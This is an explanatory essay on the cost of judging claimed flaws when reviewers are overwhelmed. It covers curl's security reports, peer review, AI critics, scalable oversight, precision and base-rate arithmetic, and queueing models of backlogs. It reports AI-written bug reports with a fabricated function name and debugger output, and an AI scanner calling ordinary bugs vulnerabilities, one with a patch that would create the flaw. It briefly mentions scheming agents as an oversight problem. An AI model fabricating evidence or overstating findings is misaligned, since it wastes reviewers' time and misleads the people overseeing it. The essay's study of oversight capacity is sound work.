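# The cost of judging claimed flaws when there are too many to check

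## What a critique is and why judging one takes work

People who maintain software, assess research or supervise AI systems regularly receive claims that something in the work is wrong. Someone has to decide whether each claim is right before anyone can sensibly act on it, and that takes time and skill. On 28 December 2023, for example, a user claimed to have found a security flaw in curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. The alleged flaw was a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket connections, which keep a two-way channel open between two computers. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, and attackers can sometimes exploit it to take over a machine.

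In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes what followed. The report had plenty of detail, proper English and a proposed fix, and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne, the platform where curl received such reports. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, Stenberg had read the code three times and found no overflow. Either the overflow did not exist or he had missed it three times. He asked the sender where exactly it would happen and got a string of answers that did not hold up. There was no overflow, and he closed the report the same afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies.

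The user's report was a critique, meaning a specific claim that a piece of work contains a flaw. The critic is the person or AI system that raises the critique. The adjudicator is whoever decides whether the critique is right and whether it matters, in this case Stenberg. A text with five comments on five different problems contains five critiques, so the adjudicator has five decisions to make. In scientific peer review, the "reviewer" is a critic rather than the adjudicator, who is an editor or, at a large machine-learning conference, an official called an area chair.

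### False, minor and serious critiques

A critique is false if the flaw it names does not exist. It is minor if the flaw exists but is too unimportant to change what anyone should do, and serious if the flaw exists and calls for action. So the adjudicator has two questions to answer, one about truth and one about importance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, take them in that order. They built an AI system that revises reviews of scientific papers, and they count a true concern as major only if resolving it could affect a principal claim of the paper, the reading of a central result or the credibility of the main evaluation. (They also keep a middle grade, for concerns that need some local analysis or a qualification.)

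Whether a flaw is minor or serious depends on what the adjudicator is trying to protect. Of the 415 reports that curl's security programme had received when Stenberg wrote, the developers confirmed 64 as security problems, another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, and the remaining 274 were neither. An ordinary bug may well deserve a fix, but it is a minor finding to someone looking for security holes.

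Some minor critiques, such as a complaint about a typo, need no investigation, but others can take as long to judge as serious ones. Suppose a critic tells the maintainer of a payroll program that one function drops the last half hour of any shift that runs past midnight. The maintainer spends thirty minutes reproducing the error, then an hour tracing where the faulty figure is used. The critique is serious if the figure is used to calculate wages, because the night staff have been underpaid, and minor if it is used only in a chart on the managers' home page. Either way she has spent an hour and a half, and she could not have known at the start which it would be. Establishing that the critique is minor may even take longer, because she has to rule out every route from the faulty figure to somebody's wages, whereas finding one such route is enough to prove it serious.

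### Why refuting can cost more than claiming

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini said that refuting bullshit takes ten times the energy of producing it, an adage repeated in *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The factor of ten is a figure of speech, but refuting does take more work, because an adjudicator who wants to reject an alleged flaw has to look everywhere it might be, even if the critic alleged it without looking.

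Zhang and colleagues give the example of an allegation that a paper's test data (examples held back for a final, fair measurement) influenced the choice of model. The allegation fits in one sentence, and anyone could make it about almost any machine-learning paper. To settle it, the adjudicator must find where the paper describes model selection, work out whether the researchers consulted the test answers at that point, and decide what evidence would be sufficient. A statement of how the researchers divided their data is not enough by itself.

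A false report takes longer to judge when it is well presented, and because security outranks other work, judging it keeps developers from fixing real bugs. Stenberg writes that curl had always received some rubbish reports, but that they used to be easy to spot and discard. Language models can give any critic competent prose, so adjudicators can no longer rely much on clumsy writing as an easy warning sign. They also can't safely discard every report that reads like machine output, because honest reporters use the same tools to translate their findings.

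Other critiques are very hard to find but almost trivial to check. One is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a brief calculation shows that the map's determinant is −2 everywhere. A second shows that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same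 point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it.

The map was harder to find than to check. Tao points out that roughly 1,300 coefficients all have to cancel to zero, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so finding such a map by brute force is highly unlikely. But in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date their computer-checked verification to the day of the announcement, and other independent checks appeared that day too.

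Alpöge's critique came with something the adjudicator could test directly. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this a witness in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. A witness is an object, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that certifies an error and that a checker can verify by looking at only a small part of the work. Their definition of a critique requires a witness, so it is narrower than the everyday one. They point out that confirming a 50-page proof is valid throughout may be infeasible, while checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before it is often manageable. They concede that some fields lack such witnesses, including any where evaluation is subjective.

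A witness helps most when the critique is true, because a witness that checks out establishes that the flaw is real and settles the dispute. When a witness fails the check, the adjudicator learns only that this piece of evidence was bad, and a persistent critic can send another.

### Bug bounties, peer review and AI critics

A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment for reports of security flaws. The entry *bug bounty* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers any way of compensating people who report software errors that attackers might exploit. The critics are outside researchers, and the adjudicators are the software's developers or their staff. The adjudicators first triage the reports, quickly sorting them by validity and urgency. In the programmes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA supports for other federal agencies, each flaw gets a severity grade from P1 to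 P5, and more severe flaws earn more money (CISA, 2024). A critic can therefore gain both by claiming that a flaw exists and by claiming that it is severe.

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' work before a journal or conference accepts it. The reviewers raise critiques, the authors answer in a written reply called a rebuttal, and the adjudicator weighs the two. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML allowed three rounds (rebuttal, reviewer's follow-up, authors' follow-up) of at most 5,000 characters each, after which an area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), an announcement from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, describes a trial in which area chairs write a first assessment before the rebuttal to guide the authors' replies. A rebuttal comes from someone who knows the work better than anyone but also wants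 the critique to fail.

AI critics are language models that write critiques of a piece of work, usually to help a person judge it better. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained such models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. People who could see the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The model would critique any summary on request, even a perfect one, but the researchers also trained it to estimate whether a critique was valid and helpful. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the approach to computer code with a critic called CriticGPT. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that AI critics help people find flaws, and adds that the critics also hallucinate problems.

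### Scalable oversight and its central assumption

AI critics are part of scalable oversight, a research field that looks for ways to help people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions from earlier work. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A good critique could help with both the shortage of time in the first definition and the shortage of ability in the second, because it shows a person where the problem is and explains what to look for.

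This works only if people can judge the critique more easily than the work. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption, and give the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. That is surely true of a real bug in a named line, but much less obvious for a bug that does not exist, as Stenberg's three readings suggest.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version of the assumption on 32 graduates. Participants rotated between answering exam questions directly, writing a critique comparing two earlier answers, and judging two such critiques. At every stage, they finished by choosing an answer to the original question. The table gives average accuracy and minutes per question for three of the five kinds of exam.

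| Exam | Answering directly | Critiquing two answers | Judging two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66%, 14.6 min | 83%, 14.6 min | 91%, 15.5 min |
| Chinese reading | 72%, 17.8 min | 79%, 13.9 min | 84%, 10.3 min |
| English reading | 49%, 18.4 min | 58%, 17.0 min | 61%, 15.8 min |

Accuracy rose at each stage on all five exams. Some of that gain is expected, since participants saw other people's work first, but on these three exams the final stage also beat a majority vote among direct answers that took comparable total effort. Judging critiques took 42% less time than answering in Chinese reading, but slightly more time in mathematics. The experiment supports the hope that critiques make people better judges, but gives much weaker support to the hope that they make judging quick. The test is also indirect, because participants compared whole answers rather than judging individual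 claims of a flaw.

Some judgements stay hard even when the work is divided into small parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much a particular experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing aims of its own. Experts may disagree about this even when it is the only question they have to answer. According to the paper, dividing the work still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. The problem of quantity has had less attention, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

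### Precision, recall, false alarms and base rates

A critic's precision is the share of its critiques that are right, so it depends on what counts as right. The 415 reports to curl had a precision of 15% if only confirmed security problems count, and 34% if ordinary bugs count as well. Recall is the share of the actual flaws that the critic reports. Nobody can calculate it for curl, because nobody knows how many flaws went unreported. Researchers therefore often plant flaws and count how many the critic finds.

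The false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that the critic wrongly flags. Critics with similar recall can have quite different false-alarm rates. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with planted flaws and clean comparison cases, their system found 95.8% of the flaws and raised false concerns in 3.3% of the clean cases. A rival system with about the same computing budget found 96.7% of the flaws and raised false concerns in 10.8% of the clean cases. The base rate is the share of all examined work that is actually flawed. Because it depends on the material, the same critic can have very different precision on two collections of work.

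### Degraded and exhausted oversight

When critiques arrive faster than adjudicators can handle them, oversight can fail in two ways. It is degraded if the adjudicators still rule on everything but their rulings get worse. It is exhausted if critiques go unjudged. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, derives both outcomes from one inequality. Let V be the number of items that arrive in some period, L the time a reviewer needs to examine one item properly, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review of everything is possible only if

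V × L ≤ C.

Naito has submissions such as patent applications in mind, but judging critiques takes up time in the same way. If forty critiques arrive in a week and each needs an hour and a half, judging them all properly takes sixty hours. A team with thirty hours can judge twenty properly and leave the other twenty unjudged, or give each one 45 minutes.

Naito uses patent offices to show the effect of hurrying. Promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application, and they go on to search less, grant more patents and grant patents that are less valid on average. Haste makes examiners more lenient, but a hurried adjudicator of critiques could err in either direction, accepting a false critique because it sounds plausible or dismissing a serious one because most of the others were false.

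Exhausted oversight is fairly easy to see, because unjudged critiques can be counted. Zhang and colleagues found it within single AI-written reviews, where one system that reported many flaws left an average of 16.6 of its 17.3 concerns per paper without a settled verdict. Marro and colleagues allow for it by giving their checkers a fixed budget and letting them mark a critique "unresolved" as well as "upheld" or "rejected". Degraded oversight can't be counted this way, because every critique still receives a verdict. To find out how many of those verdicts were wrong, someone has to judge a sample of the closed cases again, with enough time to do it properly.

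## How one reported security flaw is checked, step by step

The time it takes to judge a security report properly varies, and curl is one of the few projects that publish figures. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws), Stenberg (2025) writes that someone on the security team answers a new report within an hour on average, and that assessing it then takes from hours to several days. The team had seven members at the time. In *Death by a thousand slops*, published in July of that year, Stenberg (2025) writes that each report occupies three or four of them, because he wants colleagues to back up his verdict, and that each person spends between thirty minutes and three hours on it. Each report therefore takes between one and a half and twelve hours of skilled work. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of the others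 may have only three hours a week for it, and a single report can use up all of that time.

Figures from outside curl are scarce. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes a security company that allowed thirty minutes of an engineer's time for each finding from an AI scan. His own figure is hours to days per issue. All of these are estimates rather than logged hours.

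### Reading the report and finding the code

The adjudicator first has to work out what the report alleges, and the key sentence is easy to miss in a long report. Stenberg writes on his blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, that reports are now hundreds of lines long and often repeat themselves, because nearly every reporter uses AI. A good report starts with a short paragraph in which a person explains the problem, and curl's disclosure policy asks reporters to spend a few extra minutes making their message digestible.

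Next the adjudicator has to find the code that the report describes. The developers may have changed the function it names since the release the reporter examined. For this reason the policy gives priority to flaws that still occur in the latest release, and the team closes low- and medium-severity reports that concern only releases more than three years old. An adjudicator who looks at the wrong version may reject a flaw that affects users, or spend a morning on one that has already been fixed.

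### Reproducing the behaviour

A reproducer is a program or list of steps that triggers the claimed flaw. Writing one used to be complicated for the reporter, but Stenberg finds that AI tools now often supply good ones. If the reproducer works, the adjudicator knows the behaviour is real. If nothing happens, the flaw may be imaginary, or the adjudicator may be using a different version of curl or one built with different options. The team then has to ask the reporter questions and wait for answers.

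Some reproducers are made up. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), filed on 4 May 2025, claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory over HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. The server would do this by making two streams, the parallel channels within a connection, depend on each other. The report included code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack and a session in GDB, a debugger that pauses a running program and displays its internal state. The session showed curl crashing inside a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, with `0x4141414141414141` in one of the processor's registers. That value makes the report more convincing, because 41 is the computer's code for the letter A and the malicious server sends long runs of As. A register full of 41s would suggest that the attacker's data had ended up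 where it could do damage.

None of it was real. According to Stenberg's slides, the function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents are made up. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on an earlier talk in which Stenberg used the same example and said he had wasted "far too much time" on it.

In hindsight, the quickest way to refute the report is to check whether the function it names exists. If it doesn't, no debugger can have stopped inside it, so the reported crash and register value can't be real either. But the name is plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. An adjudicator who found no such function in curl's own code would have to search ngtcp2 as well. Another hint is that the debugger's output appears under the heading "Expected Output", an odd label for something the reporter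 had supposedly seen happen.

### Telling a vulnerability from a bug

After a reproducer shows that curl misbehaves, the adjudicator still has to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from it. curl's policy lists many problems that the team does not treat as vulnerabilities, often because they give attackers nothing they did not already have. For example, a malicious server that can crash curl could cause much the same trouble by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data. Someone who can trick a user into running a strange curl command could also trick that user into running a command that deletes their files.

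Many of these exclusions have exceptions, and ruling out the exception is often the real work.

| Reported behaviour | Usual verdict | What could make it a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious server crashes curl | Bug | Something worse than a crash can follow |
| curl leaks a little memory | Bug | The leak is large, or the leaked memory contains sensitive data |
| A transfer never ends | Bug | The flaw gets past an application's normal countermeasures |
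| The problem appears only when an application misuses curl's functions | Not a vulnerability | The documentation can be read as allowing that use |

The adjudicator must also consider whether anyone would run curl in the way the flaw requires. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), an advisory published in June, covers a use-after-free, an error in which a program accesses memory it has already freed. The error happens only if an application sets up dependencies between HTTP/2 streams, resets its connection settings and then shuts the connection down. The advisory describes the options needed for the first step as extremely rarely used. The team still counted the flaw as a vulnerability, but Stenberg has since said that he wants to reject more claims about flaws that hurt no actual user. He writes that AI models now produce odd sequences of options that nobody is likely to use,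 or that fail every time, so a developer would notice at once.

The line between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug is not sharp, and experienced people change their minds about it. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, reports that on a Friday in April 2026 he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release and then retracted it as "just a bug".

### Why a correct report can take longer than a fabricated one

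In his slides, Stenberg describes many recent reports as polished and technically correct but often wrong about security, and says higher-quality reports take more time. Suppose someone reports that a malicious server can crash curl, and this time the function exists, the reproducer works and the debugger session is genuine. The checks that would have ruled out the HTTP/3 report don't help, because this report passes them all.

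The adjudicator now has to find out whether an attacker can do more than crash curl. A crash is the worst outcome if curl always tries to read from address zero, but if the server can influence the address, the flaw might expose data or even let the attacker run code. The adjudicator then has to check whether normal builds include the faulty code and whether real applications use the options involved. As with the payroll program, showing that a flaw is minor means ruling out every way it could cause harm.

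One false detail can be enough to reject a fabricated report, but a report that accurately describes a harmless bug may be wrong only in concluding that the bug is a security flaw. Anyone with the source code can check whether a function named in a report exists, but judging what an attacker could gain requires knowing how people use curl. Few people know that, so it is hard to share this part of the work with newcomers.

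### Setting the severity

If the team accepts a flaw as a vulnerability, it rates the severity as low, medium, high or critical. A low-severity flaw is hard to exploit or unlikely to be exploited, for example because it depends on rare options. A critical one lets a remote attacker easily take over a system that runs curl in a common configuration. Only two of about eighty vulnerabilities confirmed in the five or so years before September 2025 rated higher than medium.

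Other organisations often score the same flaws with CVSS, a standard formula that yields a number up to 10. curl's policy calls CVSS a broken system, and CVSS scores can differ greatly from curl's own ratings. One flaw could make curl send private data to an impostor server before rejecting the server's invalid certificate. This can happen only if the application uses one particular HTTP/3 setup, has connected to the real server before and has switched on a feature called early data. curl's *CVE-2026-9545* rates the flaw low, while Julia's *JLSEC-2026-1220*, from the security database of the Julia programming language, rates it high, with a score of 7.5. For the use-after-free with the rarely used options, Julia's *JLSEC-2026-1197* gives a critical score of 9.8. Both scores list the complexity of the attack as low, so the unusual conditions did little to reduce them. curl's developers give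 such conditions much more weight. Which weighting is right depends on whose applications are at risk, so arithmetic can't settle it.

### Duplicates, replies and appeals

The team also has to look for duplicates, because several people may run the same AI tools on the same code. Recognising a duplicate early saves the rest of the checking. But reports of the same mistake can describe different symptoms, and two similar reports can concern separate mistakes in neighbouring code. An adjudicator who merges similar reports too readily will leave a flaw unfixed.

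Sometimes a reported flaw is already described in the project's documentation. In May 2026 a third party scanned curl with Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and sent Stenberg a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reported that three were known issues described in curl's documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

The team explains every rejection to the reporter. This can turn into a long exchange if the reporter pastes the team's questions into a chatbot and sends back its answers, perhaps without understanding either. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg says such replies include an apology and an admission of misunderstanding, then carry on.

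A rejection may not be final. If someone objects with a convincing argument, curl's maintainers reassess the case. Reporters can also appeal within the CVE programme, and if the maintainers refuse to register a real vulnerability, someone else will. Stenberg says the maintainers discussed dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it for this reason. A hasty rejection can therefore take more time than it saves.

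### Fixing and publishing

The repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Writing a first patch also tests whether the developers have understood the flaw. The main danger is making the patch too narrow. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, researchers with AI tools search the fixes for omissions and the rest of the code for similar mistakes.

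For a vulnerability, the team also writes an advisory explaining the flaw, works out which past change introduced it and which versions it affects, and registers a CVE number. Shortly before the release, it warns the organisations that distribute curl with their operating systems. The team adds fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws to the public code as usual, but keeps fixes for high and critical ones private until at most 48 hours before the release, to give attackers less time to study them.

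An ordinary bug only needs a fix, so calling a trivial flaw a vulnerability creates extra work for curl's developers and for everyone who has to respond to the advisory.

### Forty-five claims from one scan

In November 2026 the curl team had to make this distinction 45 times in a row. Anthropic had recently started OSS Scanner, a free service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Projects that join the service get their reports at once, without that review, so their maintainers do the checking that Anthropic has too few people to do. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects that already keep up with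 verified reports of high and critical flaws.

Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the results for curl arrived in a single automated email on 5 November. The scanner rated one of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities medium and the other 44 low. Each came with a report and a reproducer, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg filed them as separate issues over several days so that his colleagues would not get them all at once. By 18 November the maintainers had reached a first verdict on all of them, while also handling reports from other people.

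| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, but 91% if any real problem does, since 41 of its 45 claims pointed to something that needed fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call their findings vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, ordinary bugs had made up about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received, roughly half their share of the scanner's claims.

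However, the 11% partly reflects a change at curl. The project had begun to demand more before accepting a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability, so the same 45 claims would probably have scored somewhat better a year earlier. The scanner's ratings were not wildly exaggerated either, since all but one of its claims were in the lowest grade. Nearly all the disagreement was about whether a flaw belonged in that grade or below it.

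The claim that was completely wrong reported a flaw in curl code that was correct. Its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described, so a maintainer who trusted the report and applied the fix would have made curl less secure.

Some of the other patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix, and the reports were too long even when the problem was simple. Stenberg thinks human reporters still do much better. Eleven of the bugs remained unfixed on 18 November, and nobody had yet analysed another 23 findings that the scanner had labelled as ordinary bugs.

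Having an expert run the search does not necessarily raise the share of findings that are vulnerabilities. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the engineer found 22 issues, and the curl team treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The comparison is loose because the issues varied in severity and the engineer may not have presented all of them as vulnerabilities.

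The curl team had asked for the scan, and Stenberg says such reports help improve the program. But he also notes that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, and he thinks it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial. Leaving the service might not save the team much work, since he expects that someone else with a capable model would have found the same flaws and reported them anyway.

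## The arithmetic of cost, precision and backlog

The scan of curl produced 45 claims and five vulnerabilities, so the maintainers judged nine claims for each vulnerability they confirmed. In general, if a critic's precision is p, an adjudicator has to check 1/p claims on average to confirm one flaw. If each check takes a time t, then

checking time per confirmed flaw = t / p.

If each check takes an hour, confirming one flaw takes an average of two hours at a precision of 50%, ten hours at 10% and twenty hours at 5%. A small improvement in precision therefore saves the most time when a critic's precision is low. Raising precision from 5% to 10% saves ten hours per confirmed flaw, while raising it from 50% to 55% saves about eleven minutes.

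True and false claims need not take equally long. Each confirmed flaw comes with (1 − p)/p false claims on average, so if a true claim takes t₁ to judge and a false one t₂, the formula becomes

checking time per confirmed flaw = t₁ + t₂ × (1 − p)/p.

At a precision of 10%, there are nine false claims for every true one. If a true claim takes three hours to check and a false one takes ten minutes, reviewers spend four and a half hours for each flaw they confirm. That rises to thirty hours if the false claims are polished enough to take three hours each as well.

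### Why rare flaws make for low precision

Suppose an AI critic examines 1,000 functions in a program, and 20 of them contain a flaw. The critic has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and it raises at most one claim per function. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 flawed functions and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of its 116 claims are true, a precision of 15.5%.

This seems odd for a critic that is right about 90% of flawed functions and 90% of sound ones. But there are 49 times as many sound functions as flawed ones, so a small error rate on the sound ones swamps the true claims. With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

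p = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 20 | 98 | 16.9% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 5% | 18 | 49 | 26.9% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 64.7% |
| 200 functions are flawed | 180 | 80 | 69.2% |
| 2 functions are flawed | 1.8 | 99.8 | 1.8% |

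When real flaws are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching every flaw does. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this point about programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. In its example, a site produces a million log records a day, including ten with traces of each of two intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless records is still wrong in about a third of its alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms are false.

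The last row of the table is roughly where a careful project ends up. If the team fixes the 18 flaws and then uses a second critic, equally good but with unrelated blind spots, only two flawed functions remain for it to find, so its precision is 1.8%. A given critic should therefore have lower precision on a well-tested program like curl than on neglected code.

A lower base rate can change which of two critics looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and calculates that if only 1% of images were synthetic, one detector would have a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of several would have 13%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. The paper's main results suggest the opposite ranking.

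The assumed false-alarm rate of 10% is not pessimistic for code, since it is about the best result in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026). General-purpose frontier models that had to decide whether individual functions were vulnerable had rates of 15% to 46%. With the example's base rate and recall, those rates give a precision between 11% and 4%. The best rate, 9.7%, came from the paper's own specialised model, which the paper promotes, and newer general models have appeared since.

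### When a claim is worth showing

Low precision can be acceptable if a real find is valuable enough. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for this. They built OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, and they want it to show a finding only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let S be what a correct finding saves, V the cost of having a person verify it, and F the damage from a false alarm on top of that. If the finding is correct with probability p, its expected value is

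p × S − V − (1 − p) × F.

The adjudicator pays V either way, because nobody knows whether the claim is true until someone has checked it. F covers whatever goes wrong afterwards, for instance when a developer "repairs" code that was correct. Setting the expression above zero and collecting the terms in p gives p × (S + F) > V + F, so the claim is worth showing if

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a claim takes half an hour, a true claim saves five hours of later repairs, and a false one causes another half hour of damage on average. The break-even precision is then 1/5.5, or 18%. The critic with 18 true claims and 98 false ones has a precision of 16%, just below that. Its true claims save 90 hours, but checking all 116 claims takes 58 hours and the false ones cause 49 hours of damage, so the team loses 17 hours. If false claims did no damage beyond the time spent checking them, the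 break-even precision would be 0.5/5, or 10%, and the same critic would save the team 32 hours.

If S is smaller than V, the break-even precision is above 100%, so the reader loses V − S on every claim even if the critic is never wrong. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. If reading the critique takes two minutes and the correction saves one, the reader would have been better off without the critique, even though it is true. A critic can therefore waste a lot of time with minor critiques alone. A critic whose bug reports are 91% correct, like the scanner that examined curl, may be far below break-even for a team that only has time for vulnerabilities.

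The rule applies to each claim separately, so a group's average can be above the threshold even when some of its claims should not be shown. If 50 claims each have a 40% chance of being right and another 50 each have a 5% chance, the average is 22.5%, which is above the 18% threshold. Showing all 100 saves about 24 hours, but showing only the first 50 saves 60.

To apply the rule, a critic needs to predict roughly how long each check will take, which is hard. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) derived a similar threshold for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Their threshold is the time the programmer spends waiting for and verifying a suggestion, divided by the time an accepted suggestion saves. This equals V/S when bad suggestions do no extra harm. But their best attempt to predict verification time explained only 13% of its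 variation, hardly better than always guessing the median, so they predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion instead. Using records from 535 programmers, they calculated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of its suggestions, and that the programmers would have rejected 95% of those anyway.

S is also uncertain, and in security it can be very large. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerability scanners, argues for weighting recall nine times as heavily as precision in high-risk settings, because an attacker needs only one flaw the defenders missed. If a real find saves 100 hours instead of five, the break-even precision in the example drops from 18% to 1%.

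According to the benchmark paper, a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. That is true if someone checks all the claims. On the 1,000 functions, the first tool raises 18 true claims and 294 false ones, which take 156 hours to check at half an hour each. The second raises 5 true claims and 49 false ones, which take 27 hours. A team with 40 hours could check 80 of the first tool's claims and, picking at random, would confirm between four and five flaws on average. With the second tool, it would confirm all five and have 13 hours left.

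The calculation changes when no person has to read the claims, because V is then close to zero. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive critic for training a model to write code, where an automatic process uses the critic's verdicts. They use a stricter critic for the reviewer that people see, and accept slightly lower recall.

### How a backlog forms

Judging claimed flaws takes the adjudicator's time, which is limited. Naito's inequality gives the point beyond which a team cannot judge everything properly, but the simplest model of a queue shows that delays start well before that point.

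The University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012) sets out the model's assumptions. One adjudicator (the server) handles claims in the order they arrive. Claims arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate λ. Checking times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. If the adjudicator can judge μ claims a week, the average check takes 1/μ weeks. Nobody withdraws a claim, and the queue can grow to any length.

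Let W be the average time from a claim's arrival to its verdict, and L the average number of claims that are waiting or under examination. A new claim finds L others ahead of it on average. The adjudicator needs 1/μ weeks for each of them and another 1/μ for the new one, so W = (L + 1)/μ. (This holds even for the claim already on the adjudicator's desk, because with exponential times the work already done gives no clue to how much is left.) The average number of open claims must also equal the arrival rate times the average time each stays open, so L = λ × W. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

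W = 1 / (μ − λ).

For a team that can judge ten claims a week, the results are as follows.

| Claims arriving per week | Mean time from arrival to verdict | Mean number of open claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 11 | Grows without limit | Grows by about 1 a week |

Going from 8 claims a week to 9.5 adds 19% to the work and quadruples the delay. The team has spare capacity in both cases, but it can't save up the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one.

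At 11 claims a week, the backlog reaches about 52 after a year, and a new claim then waits more than five weeks. If arrivals fall back to nine a week, the team clears only one old claim a week, so delays continue for roughly another year.

Real claims break several of these assumptions. They often arrive in batches, as curl's 45 did, and most teams have more than one adjudicator. Checking times may also vary more than the model allows. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a version that permits any distribution of working times. If ρ is the share of capacity in use and c² is the variance of the checking time divided by the square of its mean, the average wait before a check begins is

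ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean checking time.

With eight arrivals a week and capacity for ten, ρ is 0.8. If every check takes exactly the same time, c² is 0 and a claim waits 0.2 weeks. If check times follow an exponential distribution, c² is 1 and the wait doubles to 0.4 weeks. If most checks are quick but a few take much longer, c² might be 4, and the wait is one week. The total work is the same in all three cases. Security reports can take anything from half an hour to several days, so they are probably closer to the last case than the first.

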